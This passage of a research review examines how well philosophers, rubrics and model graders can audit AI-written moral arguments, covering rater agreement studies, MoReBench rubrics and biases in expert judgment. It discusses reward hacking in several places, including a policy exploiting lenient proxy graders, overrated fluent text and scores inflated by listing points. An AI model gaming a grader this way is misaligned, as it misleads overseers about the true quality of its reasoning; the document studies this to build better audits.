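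This limit would be lower for a set of arguments that are more alike. LMCA contains a lot of junk, with an average overall score of just over 0.3, and raters easily agree that junk is worse than a good critique. A trained policy's arguments on the hospital case might nearly all be competent. If their quality varied half as much as in LMCA while the raters' errors stayed the same size, the limit would fall from 0.85 to about 0.63. The errors might also grow, because Cooper and colleagues found strength hardest to judge between about 0.2 and 0.8, where raters who differed by less than 0.3 sometimes could not find any concrete reason for the difference.

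A high correlation doesn't guarantee a small proxy–audit gap. A grader that scored every argument 0.2 higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. In 2025, only a few frontier models predicted the overall scores with lower squared error than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average score.

The ceiling also doesn't allow for mistakes that all the raters share. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and most of them have no second human rating, so the dataset largely records one person's judgment. Her colleagues' ratings suggest that she is a careful judge, but she was sometimes the outlier. One critique targets the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. It compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that because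 both face identical constraints for life, it is odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The other three raters gave the critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35. If only Cooper had rated it, the dataset would have recorded the critique as mediocre, and a model that agreed with the other three would have been marked down.

As of August 2026, the best models were still well below the LMCA ceiling of 85, though Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start reaching it in about a year. The highest published score on their wider index was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5. That score isn't comparable with the LMCA ceiling because LMCA makes up only 60% of the index. The rest comes from tests of logical consistency and decision theory, which raise the combined ceiling to about 91.

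### Model-written critiques and a trained judge

Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 dataset. The rating screen hid the source, but the raters could often tell. The model-written critiques were generally weaker, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. A judge could therefore do quite well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following its reasoning. Human raters might do the same without meaning to, even when the source is hidden. In the hospital audit a model writes everything, but training may give the later arguments a style of their own. After reading a few dozen, the philosophers may be able to tell the new batch from the old and let that affect their grades.

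In August 2026 *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested how an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rated critiques that the human expert had scored 0.1 or below. The model rated critiques from 0 to 9, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 1. Before training on expert ratings, the model gave 0.9 or above to 29% of these critiques when a model had written them (about 17 of 58) and 10% when a human had (about 4 of 42). After training on Cooper and colleagues' ratings, it scored none of them that high. The critiques all came from one division of the data into training and test sets.

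One explanation is that the untrained model gave high ratings to fluent, confident writing even when the argument was bad. Another, which the researchers point out, is that LMCA's creators used model judges to filter the model-written critiques and deliberately kept some that the best judges disagreed about or wrongly rated highly. The bad critiques that remained were more likely than average to be overrated by a model. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, since nobody selected critiques to fool Qwen in particular. But the 29% can't be used to estimate how often graders overrate bad model-written arguments in general.

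In each of five splits of the data, Qwen learned from a few hundred critiques. The study gives a count for only one split, 343 critiques, which would have taken an expert about 57 hours to rate at ten minutes each. The training closed around half of the gap in ranking accuracy between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. The improvement remained when the researchers paraphrased the test critiques, so Qwen had not simply memorised wording. The researchers acknowledge that it may still rely on superficial features that survive a paraphrase.

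This suggests that a developer could use sixty hours of philosophers' grading to build a better proxy grader instead of to run an audit, though the same grades can't serve both purposes. But the researchers tested their judge only on existing critiques. They did not train a policy to score well with it, and they expect reward hacking to be "a major challenge" when someone does.

### Research proposals, where experts hardly agreed

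The raters in the LMCA study worked together for a long time and shared a detailed rubric. Baig, Joren and Benton used a looser arrangement in *TASTE* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three research proposals for each of 45 questions about AI safety. The raters were ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them were assigned to each question, and they scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions, or about six minutes per proposal.

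The four then split into two pairs. For every five questions, each pair spent another hour discussing its disagreements, and each member revised their own scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the pair that researcher had not spoken to, which excludes agreement caused by one partner persuading the other. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

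| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues' main result is the rise from 53% to 68%, but the two figures differ in the researchers' confidence as well as in whether they came before or after discussion. Across all the preferences, discussion brought no improvement. It seems to have helped only where a researcher ended up strongly confident, and the 68% is based on just 58 comparisons. The conversations themselves probably did help in those cases, because merely averaging the partners' first scores gave 57%, no better than the 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion.

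To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. Four researchers each judged three pairs on each of 45 questions, and 19 of the 540 judgments met this standard. Baig and colleagues added pairs by comparing proposals written for different questions, then limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the final 92 pairs. Often no single person had scored both proposals in a pair, so they used scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83%.

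These filters make sense for a benchmark, because it is unfair to mark a model down on a question with no agreed answer, but an auditor can't use them in the same way. If the hospital's philosophers grade 200 arguments chosen at random and then drop every one they feel unsure about, the remaining average describes only the easy arguments. The hard ones stay in the policy's output, and a policy trained to raise its score may well produce more of them. The 77% therefore overestimates how often two auditors would agree. The philosophers could record their confidence beside each grade and report the proxy–audit gap twice, once for all the arguments and once for those they felt sure about.

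Models did poorly even on the filtered pairs. The best of 19, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, and most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5, the newest, matched it 51% of the time. The human estimate has an advantage because it comes from people who had discussed the proposals, while the models worked alone. But the models also had an advantage, since the filters had kept the clearest cases.

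It is hard to say which study gives the better forecast for an audit of moral arguments. The subject matter and the kind of expert are closer to LMCA's, but the hospital's arguments would be more like the research proposals, because one model would have written all of them on the same question and they might differ only slightly in quality. The proposals' graders also had less time, a less detailed rubric, and sometimes a topic outside their specialty, all of which a developer can change.

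### Which disagreements discussion can cure

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. Grouped more broadly, the causes look like this:

| Kind of disagreement | Causes in the research-proposal study | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading or missing information | One person misread the proposal (17%), didn't know of earlier work (9%), or both found the text confusing (6%) | 32% |
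| Differing standards | Different weight on importance, novelty and feasibility (21%), or different views of how far proposals answered the question (5%) | 26% |
| Substantive dispute | Different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work in new settings | 23% |
| Other | | 19% |

Discussion is best at correcting plain misreadings, where one person can point to a sentence the other missed. In the LMCA study, large differences over correctness often arose because someone had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, and the raters usually settled these quickly. Rereading alone should catch many such mistakes, which may be why Cooper's second look helped so much.

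Disagreements about ambiguous texts are harder to resolve. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation were perhaps the largest source of disagreements they could not easily resolve. One of the three large disagreements left after their meetings was of this type, and each side still found the other's reading implausible. Model-written critiques sometimes contain a good point followed by an example that suggests the model has not understood it, and raters disagreed about how much credit the point deserved. The hospital panel would face this problem if an argument correctly said that hypothetical consent isn't consent and then relied on what the donor would have wanted.

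When raters apply different standards, they need to decide which one to use more than they need to discuss the argument. For example, one LMCA position is that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find this view attractive at first, but it faces well-known objections. A rater could score the critique on its immediate force or on how well it survives those objections. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two but didn't always agree on how.

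A second case also remained unresolved after the raters' meetings. It concerns a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave the critique scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have considered that right, in which case the critique adds little. The rubric has a rule for this, but applying it still takes judgment.

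If panel members discuss grading until they settle on a common standard, their grades will agree more closely. This makes the audit easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the standard is right. It is better to agree on the standard using practice arguments before the audit begins. If the philosophers become stricter about unstated premises halfway through, after grading most of the earlier batch, the later batch will look worse than it is.

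Discussion helps least with substantive disputes. It can reveal that two people are relying on different intuitions about the person whose government removed their legs, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to change their mind. Baig and colleagues suggest matching reviewers to their narrow areas of expertise, which should help when reviewers disagree about how well a technique works. It would help less when they disagree about a moral intuition, because two philosophers may both be experts and still disagree.

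These disputes were less common in LMCA than its subject matter might suggest. Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true could still largely agree on how strong the critique was, and disagreements about conclusions caused far fewer problems than differences of interpretation. Cooper and colleagues add that other raters might have produced a different result. Their panel was small and its members knew each other's work. A hospital panel with a committed utilitarian and a committed Kantian could disagree more often.

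Cooper and colleagues kept every original rating alongside the revised ones, so readers can see how much discussion changed each person's ratings. The hospital panel could do the same and leave its substantive disagreements in the final grades. If two philosophers give an argument 0.8 and the third gives it 0.3 because she rejects its central analogy, recording an agreed 0.6 would hide their disagreement about the analogy, which is the most informative thing the panel learned about the argument.

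## Rating studies: philosophers' criteria applied by machines

Philosophers who disagree about the quality of an argument may still agree on smaller questions, such as whether it mentions a donor's expectations. A rubric replaces one large judgment with many small ones, which a machine can make cheaply. The main test of this approach on moral questions is *MoReBench*, released in October 2025.

### Writing and scoring the criteria

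The *MoReBench* team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. Nearly two thirds had a doctorate, and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. The experts wrote the rubrics for dilemmas in which an AI either advises a person or must act itself. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back when a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Each rubric has 23 criteria on average, with weights from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical strength. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could add missing criteria, split any that tested two things at once, and remove any that assumed a moral claim many philosophers reject.

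That reviewer would object to the first criterion in the hospital rubric, which asks an argument both to explain what the donor was entitled to expect and to weigh it against the patients' needs. The table below splits it in two and applies the new rubric to this short argument:

> The directors promised a burns unit, so the donor was entitled to expect one. But the emergency department would save more lives with the money. Breaking the promise may make future donors wary. Still, the donor would have agreed to the change after seeing the figures, so the directors may go ahead.

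| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States what the donor was entitled to expect | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Weighs the donor's claim against the patients' needs | +3 | No | 0 |
| Compares the health benefits of the two uses | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Considers whether future donors will trust the hospital | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Considers asking the donor for a release | +2 | No | 0 |
| Misstates the facts | −2 | No | 2 |

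An argument earns points for each strength it has and each fault it avoids, and the score is the percentage of the total weight earned:

$$s=100\times\frac{\sum_{p_j>0}p_j\,m_j+\sum_{p_j<0}|p_j|\,(1-m_j)}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the argument meets it and 0 if not. The hospital argument earns 9 of 14 points, for a score of 64. The equation printed in the paper would add points when an argument commits a fault. The version above fits the paper's description and roughly reproduces its published scores. A blank page would score about 10, because it has no faults and the negative criteria carry about a tenth of the weight.

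### Agreement on single criteria

To find out whether people can apply the criteria consistently, the team took 100 dilemmas and had three models answer each one. Two experts independently marked whether each answer met each criterion, a total of 7,176 decisions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

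where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose each expert passes 60% of the criteria. If they did so at random, they would both pass 36% and both fail 16%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is 0.36/0.48, or 0.75. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

For machine graders, the team used a different measure, F1. It combines precision, the share of the grader's passes that the expert also passed, with recall, the share of the expert's passes that the grader also passed:

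$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose an expert passes 60 of 100 criteria, and the grader passes 65, including 52 of those 60. For the passed criteria, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.87 and F1 is 0.83. For the failed criteria, F1 is 0.72. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.78, or 78 out of 100. A grader that passed everything would score poorly on this measure, because its F1 for the failed criteria would be 0.

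The team calculated macro-F1 separately for each of the three models' answers and for each of the AI's two roles, then ranked graders by their lowest score. GPT-5 came first with 77.46. In the example above, a grader at about this level disagrees with the expert on 21 of the 100 criteria.

It is less clear how this compares with a second philosopher. If two raters pass the same share of criteria, macro-F1 equals $(1+\kappa)/2$, so a kappa of 0.75 should go with a macro-F1 of about 87.5. But the full results list the experts' macro-F1 against each other as 74.9, which would mean a kappa of about 0.50. The two figures can't both describe the same set of labels. If the kappa of 0.75 is right, a second philosopher is much more reliable than GPT-5, whose overall macro-F1 was 77.9. If the macro-F1 of 74.9 is right, GPT-5 agrees with the experts slightly better than they agree with each other. The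 two experts in PRBench reached a macro-F1 of 81, between 74.9 and 87.5. The hospital's developers would do better to measure their own panel's agreement than to rely on either figure.

The graders also differed enormously in cost:

| Grader | Lowest macro-F1 | Cost of 7,176 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 77.46 | $156.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 76.29 | $1.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.28 | $0.86 |
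| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.21 | $259.26 |

At September 2025 prices, GPT-5 cost about 52 cents per answer and GPT-oss-120b, an open model from the same company, cost 0.6 cents. A training run of 307,200 answers would cost about $160,000 with GPT-5 or $2,000 with GPT-oss-120b. The team chose the cheaper model, although its agreement was about one point lower.

That looks like a good trade-off for ordinary answers, but none of the answers in this check came from a policy trained to maximize the grader's scores. Such training can find and amplify leniency that hardly shows up in a sample like this one. In GPT-oss-120b's favour, it was the strong grader in the medical and scientific training runs and was exploited much less than the weak one.

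### Mentioning a point and arguing it well

Two experts can agree that an argument addresses future donors' trust but disagree about whether it does so well. The hospital argument above depends on treating the donor's probable agreement as consent, and no criterion penalizes this. If its last sentence said instead that probable agreement is not consent, so the directors must keep their promise, the argument would be much better but would still score 64.

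More criteria would not necessarily help. The rubric for the Himalayan case has 20 criteria, seven of them in a category called "logical process", which is meant to test how an answer integrates moral considerations. All seven check whether the answer mentions a particular point, such as the possible loss of grant funding. The criterion closest to judging the argument requires the answer to explain how its reasoning justifies its conclusion, but a bad explanation could also meet it.

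A grader may even count a criterion as met when the text only hints at it. In one dilemma, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, and a criterion requires the answer to consider that their stunted thinking will make them play worse in tournaments. The team presents GPT-5-mini's reasoning as an example that meets this criterion, citing its remark that coaches worry the tool "may hinder critical thinking". The reasoning also mentions an approaching championship, but not that the students would play worse there, so a strict philosopher would fail it.

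Checking whether an answer mentions each point favours long answers, which have room for more points. *MoReBench* therefore includes a second score, which is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. This lowers GPT-5 from 61.3 to 15.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose answers are shorter, from 50.9 to 40.0, reversing their order. The correction is crude because it penalises careful explanation as well as padding. A model whose answers met every criterion in an average of 4,000 characters would score only 25.

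### Arguments written to be good or bad

The team also tested the rubrics on arguments of known quality. For each of 30 dilemmas, experts wrote three arguments of about 500 words each, all for the same randomly assigned conclusion. They wrote the low-quality argument to resemble the work of an average middle-school student, the medium-quality one that of a college student and the high-quality one that of a trained philosopher. GPT-oss-120b graded the arguments, and its scores differed significantly between levels.

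This shows that the rubrics can distinguish thin reasoning from thorough reasoning. However, the writers were instructed to create the difference that the rubrics count, by ignoring important considerations in the low-quality arguments and covering all of them in the high-quality ones. No writer was asked to cover every consideration and then draw a bad inference, which is the kind of defective argument that a trained policy might produce.

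*Notes on MoReBench*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that the rubrics did not distinguish well between medium and high quality, though it gives no figures. That would be a serious weakness for training, because once a policy writes mostly competent arguments about the hospital, it learns almost entirely from score differences among them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace reward hacking to graders that cannot reliably pick out excellent answers.

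In another test, a second group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the original high-quality arguments, a difference well within chance ($p=0.56$). This is reassuring, because a rubric that favoured one conclusion would train the policy to reach that conclusion rather than to reason better.

With only 30 cases, though, the published statistics are compatible with a true difference of up to about 9 points in favour of the second group or 5 in favour of the first. The random assignment also hides bias in individual rubrics. Suppose the hospital rubric gave 20 extra points to any argument for redirecting the money. Chance decided which group argued for each side, so biases like this would tend to raise both groups' averages equally. To find such a bias, the developers would need several good arguments on each side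 of the same case. They could also compare arguments for keeping promises with arguments for breaking them across many cases.

Philosophers writing as well as they could also scored surprisingly low, earning only slightly more than half the points. For its main results, the team graded the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. The models averaged 55, and the best scored 70. Their reasoning averaged about 2,800 characters, roughly the length of the experts' arguments. If both tests used the same scale, some models already outscore philosophers, most likely because they cover more of the listed points. A policy whose score rises from 55 to 70 may therefore be moving away from how philosophers argue.

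### Are the criteria too demanding?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the rubrics make models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. In June 2026, they had models write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, rubrics from three frontier models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the human rubrics' content by weight. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 against the human rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the relevant considerations, and that an answer may leave some out because a good moral analysis follows one line of thought instead of listing everything.

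This is a fair objection to counting every omission as a failure. But small models wrote rubrics about as well as large ones. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86.2%, more than the frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's own answers scored just 53.5. The test may mostly measure the ability to list many standard considerations.

Zhu and Lazar also compared how humans and models worded their criteria. They matched 5,181 pairs of criteria that made much the same moral point, one written by a human and the other by a model, then checked the same answer against both. Answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%. The human versions tended to be stricter, for instance adding a word such as "honestly" or requiring the answer to explain how a consideration affected its overall reasoning.

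The rewrite that raised scores by 18 points was meant to correct this. GPT-5.4 looked for criteria tied too closely to one line of argument and proposed changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Zhu and Lazar take the higher scores as evidence that the original wording had understated the models' competence.

Another possibility is that the new criteria are too easy. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar suggest instead that small models have the relevant moral knowledge. They concede that such rubrics cannot test whether an argument is logically valid or whether its recommendation follows from the reasons given. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no philosopher graded the answers as whole arguments.

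Rubric writers thus face a trade-off. Compound criteria caused the largest group of wrongly awarded points in the medical and scientific training runs, so splitting them should make a grader more accurate. But requiring an argument to explain how the donor's expectation affects the conclusion comes closer to testing it than requiring it to mention that expectation. If the hospital's developers simplify every criterion until a cheap grader can apply it reliably, the scores may accurately count the topics an argument mentions without testing its reasoning.

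A comparison by Zhu and Lazar suggests a partial remedy. Across 100 cases, they counted the criteria found only in the human rubrics or only in the rubrics of 11 models. Of these unmatched criteria, 816 from the models and 102 from the humans were about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Another 878 from the models and 917 from the humans were about consequences. A philosopher might therefore use a model's draft rubric to find missing criteria about the structure of an argument, but would still have to check the draft because its criteria may favour habits that the policy already has.

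The effect of rewording the rubric also matters for an audit, since a score of 80 means little without the exact wording. If the hospital's developers change the rubric partway through training, they will have to regrade the earlier arguments before claiming any improvement.

### Philosophers, lay people and models compared

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) used human readers instead of a rubric. The readers compared two answers to the same moral case and said which did better on each of five tasks: identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a clear conclusion, and noticing what further information would help.

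The first experiment used 12 dilemmas from published collections. Six models and 22 lay people answered them, and the researchers selected the best lay answer to each dilemma. The judges were 590 other lay people. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. The researchers removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details, so that the writers had to work out what mattered. Twelve professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 lay people judged.

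The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each writer's strength from wins and losses in paired comparisons. If $\beta$ is a writer's strength relative to the lay answers, a judge prefers that writer to a lay person with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. The table gives this probability for the criterion of identifying the important features, wherever the difference from lay people was statistically significant.

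| Writer | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Did not take part | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks in the first experiment, but three did worse at picking out what mattered in the second. Kilov and colleagues suggest that this is easier for models in tidy dilemmas, where much of the irrelevant detail has already been removed. But the added detail may not explain the whole change, because the second experiment also used scenarios absent from the models' training data and different lay writers and judges. All six models are now far behind the best, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. The hospital's developers could check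 by including some cases that mention the donor's conditions in the middle of irrelevant details about the building works.

The philosophers did not significantly outperform the lay writers on any of the five tasks. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a 47% preference rate for DeepSeek V3, so the judges probably had no strong preference for the philosophers. Perhaps philosophical training adds little to short answers about everyday situations, especially when the competing answers are the best of several. Or perhaps lay judges don't notice what it adds. The study can't separate these explanations because no philosophers judged the answers. Until someone does, replacing the hospital's panel with cheaper lay readers would be risky, since they might miss the slide from hypothetical to actual consent.

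### Auditing by criteria or by overall judgment

Grading by criteria makes disagreements specific. If a philosopher and the proxy grader disagree about whether an argument considers asking the donor for a release, a third person can look for a sentence that does so. The results also show which criteria the grader misapplies. Criteria leave less room for a reader's general impression of the prose to affect the grade.

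Graders who judge an argument as a whole can catch faults missing from the rubric, such as the mistake about consent. They can also give full credit to an argument that leaves out future donors because its main point doesn't need them. But they disagree with each other more, and developers can do little with a low grade that has no written reason.

The hospital project could use both. The philosophers first grade all 200 arguments as wholes, giving a short reason for each grade, and then apply the rubric to 50 chosen at random. Suppose on those 50 the proxy grader's average is 0.82, the philosophers' average using the rubric is 0.74, and their average overall grade is 0.61. The difference of 0.08 between the two rubric averages comes from the grader applying the criteria differently from the philosophers. The difference of 0.13 between the philosophers' two averages comes from what the rubric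 leaves out or weights badly, and from any general harshness in the overall grades. The batch from before training would again help separate out the harshness.

If a philosopher has time for only one method, overall judgment is the better use of that time. Machines come closer to replacing experts on single criteria, where GPT-5 may already agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other. On overall ratings of philosophical critiques, GPT-5's ratings were clearly further from the main expert's than her colleagues' ratings were. A stronger model can also recheck many of the proxy grader's yes-or-no decisions for a few hundred dollars.

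## Experiments on philosophers and other readers as judges

A philosopher's overall grade for an argument may depend on things unrelated to the argument's quality, such as what she read just before it, how the case is worded, or whether she suspects that a machine wrote it. Researchers have measured these influences on philosophers and other readers, mostly using short moral cases rather than whole arguments.

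### The order and wording of cases

Many of the experiments use the trolley problem, a pair of cases in which one death would save five people from a runaway railway car. In Switch, a bystander can divert the car onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the car's path. Philosophers disagree about whether pushing is worse, but the answer can't depend on which case a person reads first.

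Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012) that people's judgments depend on the order in which they read the two cases. Among philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they read Switch first, compared with 73% when they read Push first. Other academics and people outside universities shifted by about as much. People seem to hold weaker opinions about Switch, so those who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match.

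In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations, and the shift was about as large for philosophers as for the other participants. One point is a sixth of the scale's range, or 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly as large as the proxy–audit gap of 0.21 in the hospital example.

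The wording of a case had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read a version that described the same programmes by how many people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 79% when they read about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

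A possible defence is that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the same words had less influence on people who had already answered a case with the opposite wording.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they were familiar with the problems, had expertise in them or already held stable opinions were no less affected. An auditor spends around ten minutes on an argument, and this experiment can't show whether that much time would help when one or two minutes did not.

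A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), found slightly better results for philosophers. It tested five kinds of irrelevant influence on moral philosophers and lay people. In one case, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly changed lay people's answers but not the philosophers'. In a gamble like the one about the disease, wording did affect the philosophers, but less than it affected lay people.

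Across all five cases, however, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for testing several effects at once, and with a correction only the advantage on the gamble would remain significant. They also compared philosophers with lay people, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman's comparison group had graduate degrees. Some of the advantage may therefore come from education in general.

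Later work casts doubt on an earlier finding that people judge a moral case differently when they are the person acting in it. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates about a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. When the traveller was "you", 36% of philosophers said there was an obligation to shoot, but only 9% said so when the traveller was "Jim". Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". A second experiment with 49 philosophers also found a difference. Horvath and Wiegmann tested this kind of change with a larger sample and concluded that it probably has no effect on either group.

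Published effects may generally be too large. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive or negative wording changes moral judgments. In experiments that showed each wording to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish results that show an effect. Order and wording will probably affect the judgments of the hospital's philosophers, though perhaps less than in the most striking studies.

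### Reacting to a case and assessing an argument

Defenders of philosophical expertise can accept much of this. Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* separates having better intuitions from using them better. A philosopher's first reaction to a case may be as changeable as anyone's, but she may know which reactions to distrust and how far an argument can rely on them. Schindler and Saint-Germier's *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test* (2022) likewise distinguishes "immune" experts from "informed" ones.

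Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study partly tests how philosophers use their intuitions. After the cases, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. Some of them had apparently adjusted a general principle to fit reactions produced by the order of the cases.

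The 2015 study did not replicate this result, as the two figures were 59% and 62%. But the choice of case did affect philosophers' views on another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is morally different from harming them less directly.

Rini also objects that philosophers already know these cases and should recall their old answers, so those who shifted probably never had a settled answer, and a careful philosopher wouldn't build a theory on an unsettled reaction. The 2015 results weaken this objection, because philosophers who reported stable opinions shifted as much as the rest. Their opinions may have been less stable than they thought. If an audit asks philosophers to record their confidence beside each grade, the confident grades may therefore depend on reading order as much as the hesitant ones.

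None of these experiments asked anyone to read an argument and say whether its reasons support its conclusion, which is an auditor's main job. There is little evidence on that skill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. They also cite a 1986 study in which 40 hours of logic lectures did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known reasoning puzzle.

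The two skills also overlap. Suppose an argument compares the hospital's directors to a man who borrows money for his rent and gives it to a stranger who needs surgery. How much the comparison supports keeping the promise depends on the reader's reaction to the borrower, which could change with the wording or with the argument she read before. But a philosopher can see that an argument confuses hypothetical with actual consent whatever she thinks of the borrower. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt a low grade for an unconvincing analogy than one for a bad inference. Developers should be able to tell which kind of grade they have from the philosophers' written reasons.

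Training may also make philosophers agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a study in which Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years. They concluded that the students' verdicts on famous cases came to differ from other people's because the students had learned the standard interpretation of those cases rather than developed a general skill. If three philosophers took similar courses on promising, their agreement about the donor is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks.

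### Polished prose and suspected machines

Readers may also overrate machine-written text because it is fluent, or mark it down because they guess that a machine wrote it. Most of the evidence concerns models from before 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but we can still learn something from it about readers.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared answers about whether and why certain acts were wrong. Without knowing the sources, they rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those of university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

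In a harder test, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist (*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, 2025). Lay readers rated GPT-4o's advice higher. But Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) that some of the columns may have appeared before the model's training data ended.

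Meincke and colleagues addressed both problems in a 2023 pilot study with GPT-4. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, and they showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Asked to choose the more useful of two unlabelled replies, readers still picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among lay readers, at 59.6%. However, one sample reply can't remove every difference in style, and the readers judged how useful the advice was, which doesn't show whether the argument was sound.

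The study also included 17 academics and clergy with experience of ethical questions. Eleven of them made the direct choice, and they picked GPT-4 55.5% of the time. The published confidence interval corresponds to roughly 34% to 75%, so the experts might have had a real preference either way. The result is almost no evidence about whether expertise makes readers less susceptible to polished prose.

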